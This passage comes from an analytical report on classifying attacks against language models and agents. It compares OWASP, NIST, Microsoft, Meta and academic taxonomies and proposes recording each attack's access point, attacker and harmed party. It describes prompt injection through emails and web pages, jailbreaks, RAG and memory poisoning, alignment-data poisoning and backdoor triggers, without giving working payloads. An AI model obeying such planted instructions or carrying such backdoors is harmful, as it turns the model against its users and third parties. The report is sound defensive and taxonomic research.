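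The second hiring system's use of RAG doesn't explain the different label, because LLM01 also includes an example of a RAG document with malicious instructions. In both résumé cases, untrusted text overrides the employer's instructions and nobody alters a model, so both are prompt injections. Someone writing an incident report can add LLM08 to record that the résumé came through a retrieval system, but should not count the attack as poisoning in the strict sense.

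NIST has a similar problem with injected jailbreaks. It defines a jailbreak as a type of direct prompting attack, which it says comes from the primary user, but later lists jailbreaking among the techniques that third parties use in indirect injection. Taken literally, the definition means that a stranger's email can't contain a jailbreak. The later passage is the better guide, because a model's safety training can fail no matter who wrote the text.

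These contradictions matter most when several people label the same data. Two annotators who disagree about the résumé can both cite OWASP correctly, so more training in its scheme won't settle the disagreement. A labeling project needs a written rule for that case before it measures how often its annotators agree. Otherwise, a fault in the classification may be mistaken for annotator error.

An incident report should therefore give the code, the edition it comes from and a short description of what happened. For the string of unknown origin, the report could give NISTAML.018 from the 2025 edition, describe the string as a direct prompting attack that defeated safety training, and add that the provider has not yet established whether anyone poisoned the model.

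## Describing an attack by access point and harmed party

A short description of an attack helps other people only if everyone who writes one includes the same facts. A dimensional scheme specifies those facts in advance. The analyst records the attack's value on each of several properties instead of picking one label from a list. Security researchers used such schemes long before large language models appeared.

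### Three axes for attacks on machine learning

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses three axes to classify attacks on systems that learn to detect trouble, such as network intrusions.

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training process through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or exploits the finished system.
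- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors that people can't use it.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any input from a broad class.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the axes with a spam filter that keeps learning from new mail. If an attacker feeds the filter misleading mail so that a particular advertisement later gets through, the attack is causative, targeted and against integrity. If the misleading mail makes the filter block most of the victim's ordinary messages, the attack is causative, indiscriminate and against availability. The axes are independent, so there are at least 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes, though the researchers add that each axis, especially specificity, is a range.

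Barreno and colleagues chose these axes because each one affects the defender's problem. They model an attack as a game in which the attacker and defender take turns. Influence determines the order of moves, since someone who controls training data can act before the defender has trained the filter. The other two axes determine which mistakes harm the defender most. An integrity attack does harm through missed spam, an availability attack through wrongly blocked mail, and specificity determines whether the harm falls on a few messages or many. In the 2006 paper, they also matched defences to classes of attack, such as simpler learned rules against causative attacks and secrecy about the system against exploratory ones, but they called that part speculative.

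Researchers later extended the axes. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) explains that adversarial goals now include a third kind of security violation, privacy, in which the attacker gets confidential information out of the classifier.

The influence axis is too coarse for language models. It separates harmful fine-tuning from PoisonedRAG, but it classes a false document, an injected jailbreak and an adversarial suffix all as exploratory, even though they reach the model by different routes. It also classes both the customer who strips a model's safeguards and the stranger who tampers with a shop's dataset as causative attackers. The game also has only one defender, whose losses usually match the attacker's gains, whereas a chatbot has a user, an operator and a provider, and an attack can hurt one of them without another noticing.

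### Dimensions for attacks that mix types

Hunt and Hansman (2005) designed a scheme to help computer emergency response teams consistently describe the growing number of attacks they sort every day. Its four dimensions are the attack vector (how the attack works and spreads), the target, the vulnerability and the payload.

The Slammer worm shows why this helps. In *AVOIDIT A Cyber Attack Taxonomy*, Simmons, Ellis and colleagues classified it along the four dimensions. It was a worm that spread over networks, and it targeted Microsoft's SQL Server 2000. It exploited a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets input overrun its allotted memory), and its payload was a flood of traffic. With a single list, an analyst would have had to choose between "worm", "buffer overflow" and "denial of service", even though all three are correct.

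Dimensions only partly solved the problem. Simmons and colleagues report that Hansman and Hunt left for future work a better treatment of "blended" attacks, which can exploit several vulnerabilities. The scheme Simmons and colleagues propose gives the Slammer worm two entries, one for a misconfiguration, with a recommended list of permitted connections, and one for the buffer overflow, with a recommended patch.

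The access point is also a practical place to start. OASIS's *Blended threats*, a post to a standards group's mailing list, describes the Code Red worm as fitting more than one category but adds that blended threats usually have an entry point. Álvarez and Petrović (2018), in *Encoding a Taxonomy of Web Attacks with Different-Length Vectors*, likewise put the entry point first among nine properties of an attack on a website. They list mutually exclusive categories as one feature of a good taxonomy, but knowingly keep one property whose values can overlap because it is useful. Classifying attacks by harmed party requires the same compromise, since an attack often harms more than one party.

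### Seven access points and four harmed parties

The scheme below is a proposal, not a published standard. It divides the influence axis into seven access points and replaces the single defender with the four parties.

| Access point | What enters there | Who can usually put it there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text or ratings that the provider trains on | Anyone whose text the provider collects, and its annotators |
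| Fine-tuning upload | Examples or a scoring program that a customer submits | The operator, and whoever supplied its data |
| Weights | Direct changes to the model's numbers | The provider, or anyone who distributes an altered copy |
| System prompt | The application's standing instructions | The operator |
| User message | Whatever the user types or pastes | The user |
| Retrieved or tool content | Documents, web pages, emails, tool results | Often anyone |
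| Stored memory | Entries written straight into the memory store | Someone with write access |

The harmed party is the user, the operator, the provider or a third party. Combining these four with the seven access points gives 28 cells. An analyst can place an attack in a cell as follows.

1. Describe what happens when the attack succeeds in the system concerned.
2. Identify the material the attacker supplied, and trace it back to the first access point it passed through.
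3. Ask who is worse off as a direct result.
4. Add a second value only if the attack needs material in two places or directly damages two parties.
5. Write "unknown" where the evidence runs out.

In step 2, the access point is where the material enters, even if it takes effect elsewhere. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights, but the harmful examples arrive in an upload. MINJA leaves false records in an agent's memory, but the attacker only sends user messages. Who wrote the material doesn't matter at this step. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a chat and asks for a summary, the access point is the user message.

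An ordinary question or plain request does not count as attacker's material, even if the attacker types it. For example, a customer who has removed a model's safeguards still has to ask for something forbidden, but the original model would have refused that request. The brand name that activates Phantom does not count either, because it comes from an innocent user. PANDORA needs two values for access point, because Deng and colleagues wrote instructions for each GPT and also gave it files.

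For step 3, the attacker doesn't count as a harmed party. Embarrassment and legal trouble for the operator or provider don't count either, unless the attacker was trying to cause them. Almost any successful attack embarrasses the company whose name is on the chatbot, so if these harms always counted, nearly every attack would count as harming the operator and the provider, and the property would barely distinguish one attack from another. When one company is both operator and provider, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, damage to the application counts as harm to the operator, and damage to the model counts as harm to the provider.

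Álvarez and Petrović's scheme offers a precedent for step 5 by including the value "unknown" for attacks in which someone ran code on a server and nobody can tell what the code did.

### The four cases and the clear examples

| Attack | Access point | Harmed party |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother story, no system prompt | User message | Third party |
| Email that has sales figures forwarded | Retrieved or tool content | User |
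| Backdoor that produces gibberish | Training data | User, operator |
| Pirate poem from a translation app | User message | Operator |
| PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG | Retrieved or tool content | User, sometimes a third party |
| Phantom, to cause refusals or threats | Retrieved or tool content | User |
| AgentPoison | Stored memory, or retrieved content | User, third party |
| MINJA | User message | Another user, third party |
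| Planted text that an agent saves (Yang and colleagues) | Retrieved or tool content | User |
| Email that has threats sent to the user's contacts | Retrieved or tool content | Third party |
| Web page that has Bing Chat run a gift-card scam | Retrieved or tool content | User |
| PANDORA | System prompt, retrieved content | Third party |
| Stranger's file that has a company's bot give forbidden answers | Retrieved or tool content | Operator, third party |
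| Customer removes safeguards for private use | Fine-tuning upload | Third party, or provider |
| Customer offers the altered model to the public | Fine-tuning upload | User or third party |
| Stranger tampers with a shop's dataset | Fine-tuning upload | Operator, user |
| Annotator plants a jailbreak trigger | Training data | Provider, third party |
| Company hides a backdoor in a bank's loan model | Weights | Operator |
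| Someone uses a planted trigger | User message | Third party |
| Someone uses an adversarial suffix | User message | Third party |

The table leaves out the developer whose harmless data accidentally weakened a chatbot, because that case had no attacker and so no attacker's material to trace.

These attacks occupy 18 of the 28 cells. Some of the empty cells represent attacks that would be odd but possible, such as one through the system prompt that harms the operator, who normally writes it. An intruder in the operator's account could carry out that attack.

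### What the two properties separate

Describing attacks this way helps most with harmful fine-tuning. The three attacks in the table share an access point and got the same answers to the working questions, but the operator is a harmed party only when a stranger has tampered with the dataset. A provider that filters its records for fine-tuning uploads that harmed the operator will therefore find the deceived shops and exclude the customers who wanted a model without safeguards. NIST separates the same two groups by what the attacker controls.

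The access point also distinguishes MINJA from PoisonedRAG. The answer to all three working questions is no for both attacks, but MINJA enters through a user message and PoisonedRAG through a document. Checking where documents came from could help against PoisonedRAG, but it would not stop a MINJA user from planting records by chatting. The obvious remedy for MINJA is keeping each user's memory separate.

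Attacks made through the user message can harm different parties. The pirate poem uses some of the operator's computing time and weakens its control over its product, while the grandmother story puts people outside the conversation at risk. OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications places both under LLM01, prompt injection.

A trigger now appears twice in the description, once when the annotator plants it and once when somebody types it. Only the typed trigger looks like an adversarial suffix.

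### Attacks that still share a cell

Six rows of the table list retrieved or tool content as a possible access point and the user as a harmed party. These attacks range from a false statement about a chief executive to a scam, and no single defence handles them all, so the scheme seems to need at least one more criterion. Four obvious candidates are whether the attacker is the user, whether the effect persists, which security property the attack violates, and whether the attacker's text contains an instruction.

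A candidate is worth adding only if it separates attacks that need different treatment. The table applies each candidate to five pairs of attacks that share a cell. "Persists" here means that the material keeps affecting later sessions without the model rereading the original source.

| Pair that shares a cell | Attacker is the user? | Effect persists? | Property violated | Contains an instruction? |
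|---|---|---|---|---|
| False document; email that has sales figures forwarded | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Email obeyed once; email that an agent saves as a preference | Same | Different | Same | Unclear |
| Email that has sales figures forwarded; web page that runs a scam | Same | Same | Unclear | Same |
| Homework helper stripped of safeguards; shop's bot trained on a tampered dataset | Same | Same | Same | Same |
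| Planted trigger in use; adversarial suffix | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The working question, whether an attack overrides trusted instructions, is a better test than whether its text contains an instruction. Both tests separate the false document from the email, but the working question copes better with attacks that aren't worded as commands. The email in Yang and colleagues' example is phrased as a fact about what the user wants, yet an agent that believes it will send invoices to a stranger. AgentPoison's records are examples, but they can still replace a doctor's request with a deletion. Whether the text contains an instruction does predict which attacks a detector of commands will miss, so an analyst who has to choose a detector can quote or summarise the wording in the description.

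**Which property the attack violates** separates the same pair only because of the examples chosen. The false document damages integrity and the forwarded figures damage privacy, but an email that makes the assistant summarise a contract wrongly also damages integrity, and it is still an instruction. Classifying the four hard cases doesn't require this property, though someone studying the kinds of damage attacks cause could use NIST's goals for it.

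The question about safety training separates the forwarded figures from the scam, because only the scam involves something the model should refuse to do for anyone. The record therefore keeps two of the three working questions and drops the one about altering training data or weights, which is mostly redundant once the access point is known.

Descriptions of memory attacks need to record **persistence**, because deleting the email doesn't stop an agent that has already saved it. It is better to name where the material remains, since a yes or no wouldn't tell the operator where to look. Yang and colleagues' attack is then "tool content, then stored memory", and MINJA is "user message, then stored memory". The same notation covers a user whose dishonest feedback goes into training data. It also makes the third working question redundant, because the answer is yes whenever training data, a fine-tuning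 upload or the weights appear anywhere in the route.

**Whether the attacker is the user** does not distinguish the two cases that most need distinguishing. Neither the company behind the homework helper nor the stranger who altered the shop's dataset is the user, so the answer is no for both. In principle the harmed party separates them, since only the shop is a victim. But a provider that has just seen dangerous advice reach students may not know whether the operator is a victim, and would have to decide who attacked before it could record who was harmed.

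Recording the attacker's role solves this. The role can be any of the same four parties or "unknown", and an employee or contractor who acts against their employer counts as a third party. The attacker is then the operator in the homework helper case and a third party in the shop bot case. In both cases, the role is correctly recorded as "unknown" until the provider finds out who the attacker is. The role also shows that a stranger wrote the email that a user pasted into the chat, which the access point alone would not reveal.

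None of the candidate properties distinguishes a backdoor trigger from an adversarial suffix, and no other property of how they are typed would. The difference is that an attacker planted the trigger earlier by poisoning the model, so the planting needs to be recorded separately.

The full record now has a route, a harmed party, an attacker and two yes-or-no answers. Even without the notes on where material remains, that allows

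28 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 448

combinations. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections alone, uses nine yes-or-no dimensions and so has 2⁹ = 512, with a hand-built example of each. Large numbers like these are harmless if people fill in a form and never try to print the whole grid. But a survey of a hundred attacks will leave most combinations empty, and each additional property takes time and gives annotators another chance to make a mistake.

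Properties can also depend on one another. *The Devil is in the Context* describes injected text that activates only when the user asks about a chosen topic, so the resulting behaviour is always on topic. An analyst who counted the trigger and the on-topic behaviour as separate findings would count one fact twice. The third working question had the same fault.

### Attacks with two entry points

Some attacks require the attacker to place material in two places at different times. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* describes this possibility in older systems, where a causative attack may influence both the training data and the data the system later classifies.

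*Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a version for language models. The attacker first adds poisoned examples to the data used for alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave as people want. The examples could come from a public dataset, a hired annotator or a user's feedback. Later, someone plants an instruction in text that the model reads, and the poisoning is meant to make the model more likely to obey it.

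The researchers aligned each model twice, with and without the poisoned examples:

f_c = A(f, D)

f_p = A(f, D ∪ D′)

Here f is the starting model, A the alignment method, D the clean data and D′ the poisoned examples. D contained 1,000 examples and D′ contained 100. Each model was then given an ordinary task, such as summarising a text or detecting spam, along with a planted instruction to do a different piece of work. Seven tasks served both as the original job and as the planted one, which made 49 pairings. On the stricter of two scores, an attack counted as successful only if the model did the planted task correctly and didn't do the original one.

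With one of the two alignment datasets, Llama-3-8B scored 0.37 after clean alignment and 0.70 after poisoned alignment. Across four open models and both datasets, the increase ranged from 0.06 to 0.33. On the looser score, which does not require the model to also do its original task, Llama-3-8B rose only from 0.56 to 0.71. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini through Microsoft's fine-tuning service, and its score rose from 0.40 to 0.60 with one dataset and from 0.52 to 0.69 with the other.

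Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. Llama-3-8B scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, after clean alignment and 63.6% after poisoned alignment.

Shao and colleagues distinguish their attack from a backdoor because it has no fixed trigger. The poisoned model becomes more likely to follow planted instructions, including kinds that were not in the poisoned data. For comparison, they adapted Rando and Tramèr's attack, which uses a single trigger word, and found that it did not make the model easier to inject. The planted tasks were harmless, so safety training was not involved. The attack as a whole belongs in the first table's row for injection and poisoning with safety training intact, which had no example until now.

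A single record with two access points would describe the attack correctly but lose some useful facts. The person who poisons the data and the person who plants the instruction need not know each other. The injection may also succeed without any poisoning, since the clean model already scored 0.37, and

0.37 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.53

so more than half of the poisoned model's score would have been there anyway. An investigator who finds a successful injection can't conclude that somebody poisoned the model, and one who finds poisoned data can't conclude that anybody has exploited it. It is safer to record each stage separately and link the two records.

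| Attack and stage | Attacker | Access point | Harmed party | Defeats safety training? | Overrides trusted instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: poisoning | Third party or user | Training data | Provider | No | No |
| Shao and colleagues: injection | Third party | Retrieved or tool content | User | No | Yes |
| Rando and Tramèr: planting the trigger | Third party (the annotator) | Training data | Provider, third party | Not until someone uses it | No |
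| Rando and Tramèr: using the trigger | User | User message | Third party | Yes | No |

For GPT-4o mini, the access point for the poisoning stage would be the fine-tuning upload, and the harmed party would be the model's operator.

For a string of unknown origin, the provider completes one record for its use and links it to another for its planting. In the planting record, the provider enters "unknown", including for whether any planting took place. If the provider later finds the string in an annotator's ratings, it fills in the planting record and leaves the use record unchanged. If the string turns out to be an adversarial suffix, the provider deletes the planting record.

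A new stage begins only when someone supplies new material at another access point. MINJA and the attack by Yang and colleagues each have one stage, because the agent itself carries the text into memory. The kill chain by Brodt and colleagues divides attacks more finely and counts persistence as a separate stage, so one record here can cover several of its stages. PANDORA also needs only one record, because the same person supplied the instructions and the files as parts of one product.

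Counting linked records as one incident keeps two-stage attacks from being counted twice. The first stage may help or hinder the second. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which poisoning made membership inference easier, and other work in which a backdoor made it harder to copy the model afterwards.

### The trouble with "harmed party"

An operator can often check which access point an attacker used by looking at logs and files. Deciding who was harmed takes more judgement, because harm depends on what happens after the model replies.

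In PoisonedRAG, the harmed party depends on the planted answer and on who runs the chatbot, even when the technique, the access point and perhaps the success rate are the same. If the planted answer is that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, the user is misinformed and little else follows. If it is that a healthy company faces bankruptcy, the company may suffer more than the person who asked. If a shop's chatbot recommends a competitor, the operator loses a sale.

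Typed jailbreaks have a similar problem. The model gives the same reply to someone who wants to use dangerous instructions as to someone who only wants to see whether the trick works, but the second person harms no third party. Most of the attacks in the table come from experiments in which researchers attacked their own systems and harmed nobody.

The record should therefore say whether the harm is potential or actual. *The Devil is in the Context* similarly separates the effect an attacker intends from the behaviour an agent shows. A benchmark offers only potential harm, which the analyst can infer from the attack's goal. An incident report should give the actual harm first, then any potential harm that hasn't occurred. Without that distinction, a chart of "attacks that harmed third parties" could consist largely of jailbreaks that nobody ever put to use.

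An attack can harm several parties at once, to different degrees. When MINJA gives a doctor the wrong patient's prescription, the doctor is the user, but the patient may be the one harmed. Threats sent from a user's account frighten the people who receive them and may also get the user into trouble. Listing every such party makes the value less informative, but listing only the worst affected requires a ranking that people will dispute. Listing all the directly harmed parties is more honest, as long as a survey that reports percentages warns that they add up to more than 100.

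The label "user" also doesn't show how many users an attack harms. Álvarez and Petrović record this in a separate property, scope, which distinguishes attacks on one user or group from attacks on everyone who uses the service. For language models, the access point roughly indicates the scope. Poisoned pretraining data can reach everyone who uses the model, a fine-tuning upload reaches one operator's users, and an email usually reaches one mailbox. A shared memory or a popular web page can reach far more people than the access point suggests, so in those cases the description should include the number of users.

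People sometimes disagree about whether an attack harmed anyone. In the Fable 5 dispute, the access point was presumably the user message. It is hard to name anyone who was worse off on Anthropic's account or Moussouris's, but the government evidently thought the potential harm serious enough to suspend access. An analyst could record the harmed party as "third party, potential" and say whose judgement that is.

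## Choosing between categories and dimensions

Recording several fields for each attack takes more work than assigning a single label, and whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what the classification is for. A team labelling thousands of attacks needs its members to agree on the labels. A benchmark designer needs to see what existing tests miss, an operator needs to choose a defence, and a company responding to an incident needs to know who should act.

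### A grid and a single axis

Two large classifications from 2026 took nearly opposite approaches. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Karthik Raghu Iyer and three colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the attacks named in 932 papers from a public database of attack research. They merged the resulting 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted all but 161 of these into a list of 507 entries. The list has 430 types of attack and 77 methods of finding attacks, such as the automated search that produces adversarial suffixes. The researchers wrote 106 of the entries themselves, for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned.

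The researchers also place each entry in a grid. The rows show the attacker's target, and the columns show the technique, defined by the safeguard it gets around. The numbers below count entries, and "tested" marks cells covered by at least one of six public benchmarks.

| Target | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
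|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past safety training | 78, tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, tested | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Extract information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The grid covers only attacks on a model in use, so it includes adversarial suffixes, under obfuscation, but has no cell for planted backdoors or harmful fine-tuning. The extraction also found 414 types of training attack, which the researchers left out. The true number is probably higher, because they had told Gemini to skip such attacks.

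Damianakis and Psounis's PIAtlas (October 2026) classifies attacks only by how the attacker constructs the injected text. It leaves out where the text enters, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording, because an attacker can change all of these and keep the same construction. PIAtlas groups 34 techniques into six classes, one for each part of a text that can sway the model: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it describes and the form of answer it demands.

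The grid has two dimensions, but every attack gets exactly one cell, so in practice it is a list of 24 categories. PIAtlas has only one axis, but a text can belong to several classes at once, so an annotator in effect answers six yes-or-no questions. That allows

2⁶ − 1 = 63

combinations with at least one class. In a set of 4,663 attack templates from benchmarks, 41 of them occurred, although about three-quarters of the templates belonged to only one or two classes.

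For hybrid attacks, the number of axes matters less than whether an attack can have more than one value on the same axis. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into seven types and files any that fit several under their "dominant mechanism". This keeps the list tidy, but a reader who looks up an attack can't tell whether it has a second mechanism.

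To argue for a single axis, Damianakis and Psounis tried to place all 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes into the six classes of PIAtlas. They placed 779 (52%) in at least one class. The other 709 described something else, such as a goal, a delivery route or a stage in the model's life, and none required a seventh class. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two researchers did the matching themselves and could usually say that a category that fitted none of the six classes described a different property.

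The comparison is better evidence that existing schemes mix several properties in one list. In Iyer's grid, the columns "persuasion" and "obfuscation" describe how an attacker words a text, while "indirect injection" describes where the text comes from. A persuasive text on a web page therefore fits two columns but has to go in one.

### Whether people label the same attack alike

The same attack often goes by several names. GCG, the best-known search method for adversarial suffixes, appeared under 29 names in the 376 papers that mentioned it. AutoDAN, another automated method, had 11 names in 259 papers. A survey that counts names will count each method many times. Iyer and colleagues had to define more than 50 groups of variant names by hand, with rules to keep specific methods from being merged into broad terms such as "gradient-based".

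Their software also missed attacks. An expert reread 13 of the papers and found that Gemini had missed nine of the 85 attacks they described. All nine, including PoisonedRAG, were less well known.

A shared list of names eliminates duplicates, but people can still disagree about where an attack belongs. The researchers checked for disagreement twice, once with two human experts and once by having a second model repeat Gemini's work.

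| Who labelled the attacks | Attacks | Same entry out of 507 | Same cell out of 24 | Same target out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, working separately | 115 | 70.4% | 86.1% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 63.0% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

The two models seldom disagreed about the attacker's target. When they did agree on it, they also agreed on the technique in

80.5 ÷ 94.5 ≈ 0.85

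or 85% of cases. Technique is harder because the annotator has to decide which safeguard an attack gets around, and some attacks get around two. The experts had most trouble with attacks that extract information, and put 6 of the 15 in different cells.

PIAtlas has a larger set of labels but a weaker check on them. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 attack texts, made up of the 4,663 benchmark templates and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers or where each text came from. The two sets of labels were compared with a score called micro-F1:

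F1 = 2B ÷ (2B + M + H)

Here B is the number of labels both gave, M the number only the model gave, and H the number only the human gave. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The scores were 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

These scores give partial credit. The full set of classes matched exactly for 87.3% of the texts, but the full set of techniques did for only 56%, so Damianakis and Psounis base their findings mainly on the classes. Errors still affect the class totals. The model found social engineering in 67% of the competition texts, but the estimate fell to 59% after a correction based on the human labels.

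The larger limitation is that only one person did the checking, and that person had helped design the classes and write the rules. The results show that a model can apply the scheme much as its designer does. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the results can't show whether two outsiders would agree with each other. We therefore can't conclude from their 87.3% and the 86.1% for Iyer's two experts that the schemes are equally reliable.

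Some evidence suggests that the classes reflect real patterns in the texts. Damianakis and Psounis used software to group the benchmark templates by similarity, without access to the labels. The groups matched the labels with a score of 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Sorting the templates by benchmark alone gave 0.40. But templates from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same group, even when they used the same techniques, so each benchmark's wording also strongly affected the grouping.

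PIAtlas also gives an idea of what extra fields cost. Across all the yes-or-no decisions about classes, the model and Damianakis agreed 97.7% of the time. If disagreements on the six classes were independent, all six answers would match in

0.977⁶ ≈ 0.87

or 87% of texts, which is almost exactly what happened. By the same arithmetic, a record with five fields and 95% agreement on each would match completely only

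0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the time. The 95% is just an illustration, since nobody has yet tested annotators on the record of access point and harmed party. Agreement will probably be higher on the access point than on the harmed party.

When analysts disagree about one field, the rest of the record is still usable. If two analysts agree that an attack came in by email but disagree about who was harmed, someone counting email attacks can use either record. If analysts instead pick one label from a list and pick differently, their records may have nothing in common. A project that uses several fields should therefore report agreement for each field, because a single figure for agreement on complete records would make the data look less usable than they are.

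### What a classification reveals about testing

The six benchmarks in Iyer's audit cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, accounts for four of them. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents against injected instructions, both cover the other two, and the remaining three benchmarks add nothing new. The result looks very different if one counts entries instead:

(78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0) ÷ 507 ≈ 0.81

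About 81% of the entries are in cells that some benchmark covers, while the share of cells covered is lower. Both figures are correct, but Iyer and colleagues prefer the share of cells because the number of entries in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it and is a poor measure of the danger. But counting cells gives a cell with one entry the same weight as a cell with 125.

None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service, however the attacks are counted. In one published attack of this kind, reasoning models produced up to 46 times as much text as usual while still giving correct answers. A benchmark that checks only the answers would miss such an attack, so testing for it requires measuring cost and delay.

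The cell for getting past safety training by indirect injection has no entries, and no benchmark in the audit covers it. Injected jailbreaks belong there, such as the one Greshake and colleagues demonstrated against Bing Chat in 2023. An appendix to *Talk is (Not) Cheap* explains that the cell is empty because published attacks of this kind combine two columns. They put persuasion or obfuscation inside the injected text to defeat safety training, but the grid assigns each attack to only one column, and the benchmarks test one technique at a time.

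Another classification rule keeps attacks out of this cell. Attacks that succeed when the model writes something harmful are classed as targeting safety training, and those that succeed when it takes an action are classed as hijacking. The email that makes an assistant send threats therefore belongs in the hijacking row, where indirect injection has 45 entries and two benchmarks. The cell is empty partly because of these rules, so its emptiness is poor evidence that injected jailbreaks are rare.

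It does show that the six benchmarks don't measure how often text planted in a document gets a model to write what its safety training should prevent. Suitable test cases exist. Damianakis and Psounis note that TaskTracker, a 2025 dataset that the audit did not include, places harmful requests inside data. But its creators built it for a detector that reads a model's internal activity, so it doesn't by itself provide a standard score for how often safety training fails. The Gray Swan competition also comes close, but its harmful goals were actions rather than text. Iyer and colleagues point out that private test suites may cover the cell.

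The cell for extracting information by indirect injection is stranger, because it contains two benchmarks but no attacks. The researchers placed attacks and benchmarks in the grid differently. They assigned many attacks to a column based on each attack's position in the list of 507. For the benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo, they recorded how the attack reached the model separately from what the attacker wanted. The second method gave the more sensible result, since stealing data through a planted instruction is one of the most common aims of injection.

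Unlike the grid, PIAtlas can show that AgentDojo and the other agent benchmarks researchers often use to test defences contain only two to four of the six classes. The attackers in LLMail-Inject, who faced working defences and could adapt to them, disguised the source of the text in 76% of cases, compared with 35% in the benchmarks, and made the text harder to read in 69%, compared with 5%. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo without being tested against much of what a determined attacker would try. LLMail-Inject is only one competition, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

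A benchmark can therefore look thorough when its attacks are classified by one property and narrow when they are classified by another. Someone looking for gaps should first choose which properties to classify by, and accept that gaps in other properties won't show. For instance, neither classification would show that tests neglect attacks that harm third parties, because neither records who is harmed.

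### What filters and bug bounties go by

Companies that sell or run defences also label attacks, but they use different labels. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a filter for applications on its cloud, divides attacks into "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks". Microsoft lists the attacker and entry point for each kind. The user attacks through the prompt, and a third party attacks through content such as an email. This division closely resembles the record's attacker and access point fields.

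The category of user prompt attacks does not separate jailbreaks from injections. It includes attempts to get past safety training and attempts to get past the operator's system prompt, so the grandmother story and the pirate poem both belong there. The shield for user prompts used to be called "Jailbreak risk detection", and the service still labels its findings "jailbreak". An operator who adds up those findings will count some attacks that broke only the operator's own rules.

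The subtypes are based on other properties. Four of them, including role-play and encoded text, appear in both lists and describe how the attacker writes the text. The list for documents has six more, which mostly describe the attacker's goal, such as fraud or information gathering. One planted email could easily fit both kinds of subtype. This overlap matters little in a filter, which only has to flag attacks, but it would make the subtypes poor categories for counting them.

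Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), a small model that labels text as benign, injection or jailbreak, made the distinction that Microsoft did not. "Injection" means text containing instructions that seem out of place, and "jailbreak" means an open attempt to override the system prompt or the model's training. Meta advised developers to check outside content for both, but to check users' messages only for jailbreaks, because users are supposed to give the model instructions. It also warned that the labels overlap. Injected text that uses a jailbreak technique is labeled a jailbreak, so the label no longer indicates that the text may have come from someone other than the user.

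Meta dropped the injection label in the second version of its Prompt Guard filter, released in April 2025, which labels text only as benign or malicious. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* calls the earlier aim, detecting any text that might lead a model to follow instructions it wasn't meant to follow, "too broad to be useful". Text now counts as malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Meta's guide for developers, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, still defines injections and jailbreaks separately, although the filter no longer has separate labels for them.

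With both versions set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts, the larger of the second version's two models caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks in a private test, while the first version caught 21.2%. Meta credits a new training method for the increase, so the figures don't show that two labels are better than three.

An application that checks messages and documents separately loses little from the missing label, because it already has a record of where each text came from. A filter that receives only the text can't reliably identify its source, which is a good reason to take the access point from the application's logs instead of a classifier's label. A drawback of the new definition is that the filter may label as benign an email that politely asks the assistant to forward some sales figures, because the request doesn't openly contradict any earlier instruction.

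OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts third-party injections against a victim's agent but excludes jailbreaks. The acceptance rule requires the attacker and the victim to be different people, while the exclusion depends on what the attack defeats. An email that makes an agent send threats could therefore meet the rule and also fall under the exclusion. Someone reporting it would do better to describe the attacker, the victim and the route before using the word "jailbreak", so that OpenAI can see that a stranger can turn the agent against its user.

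### What short names do well

Names such as "jailbreak" and "indirect prompt injection" are still useful because they are easier to search for, remember and put in a headline than a row of coded fields. NIST, OWASP, MITRE and Meta define them differently, but including a one-sentence definition solves most of that problem.

A good category also helps an operator choose a defence. Iyer and colleagues define each of their six techniques by the defence that would stop it. Obfuscation, for example, would fail against a model that could decode every disguised text, and indirect injection would fail against one that could always identify the source of its instructions. These perfect defences don't exist, but the definitions show an operator what kind of defence to look for. Xu, Hu and colleagues classify jailbreaks mostly by how attackers create the prompts, but they classify defences by the stage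 at which each one acts, for example before or after the model answers. A reader who has identified the type of attack still doesn't know which defence to choose.

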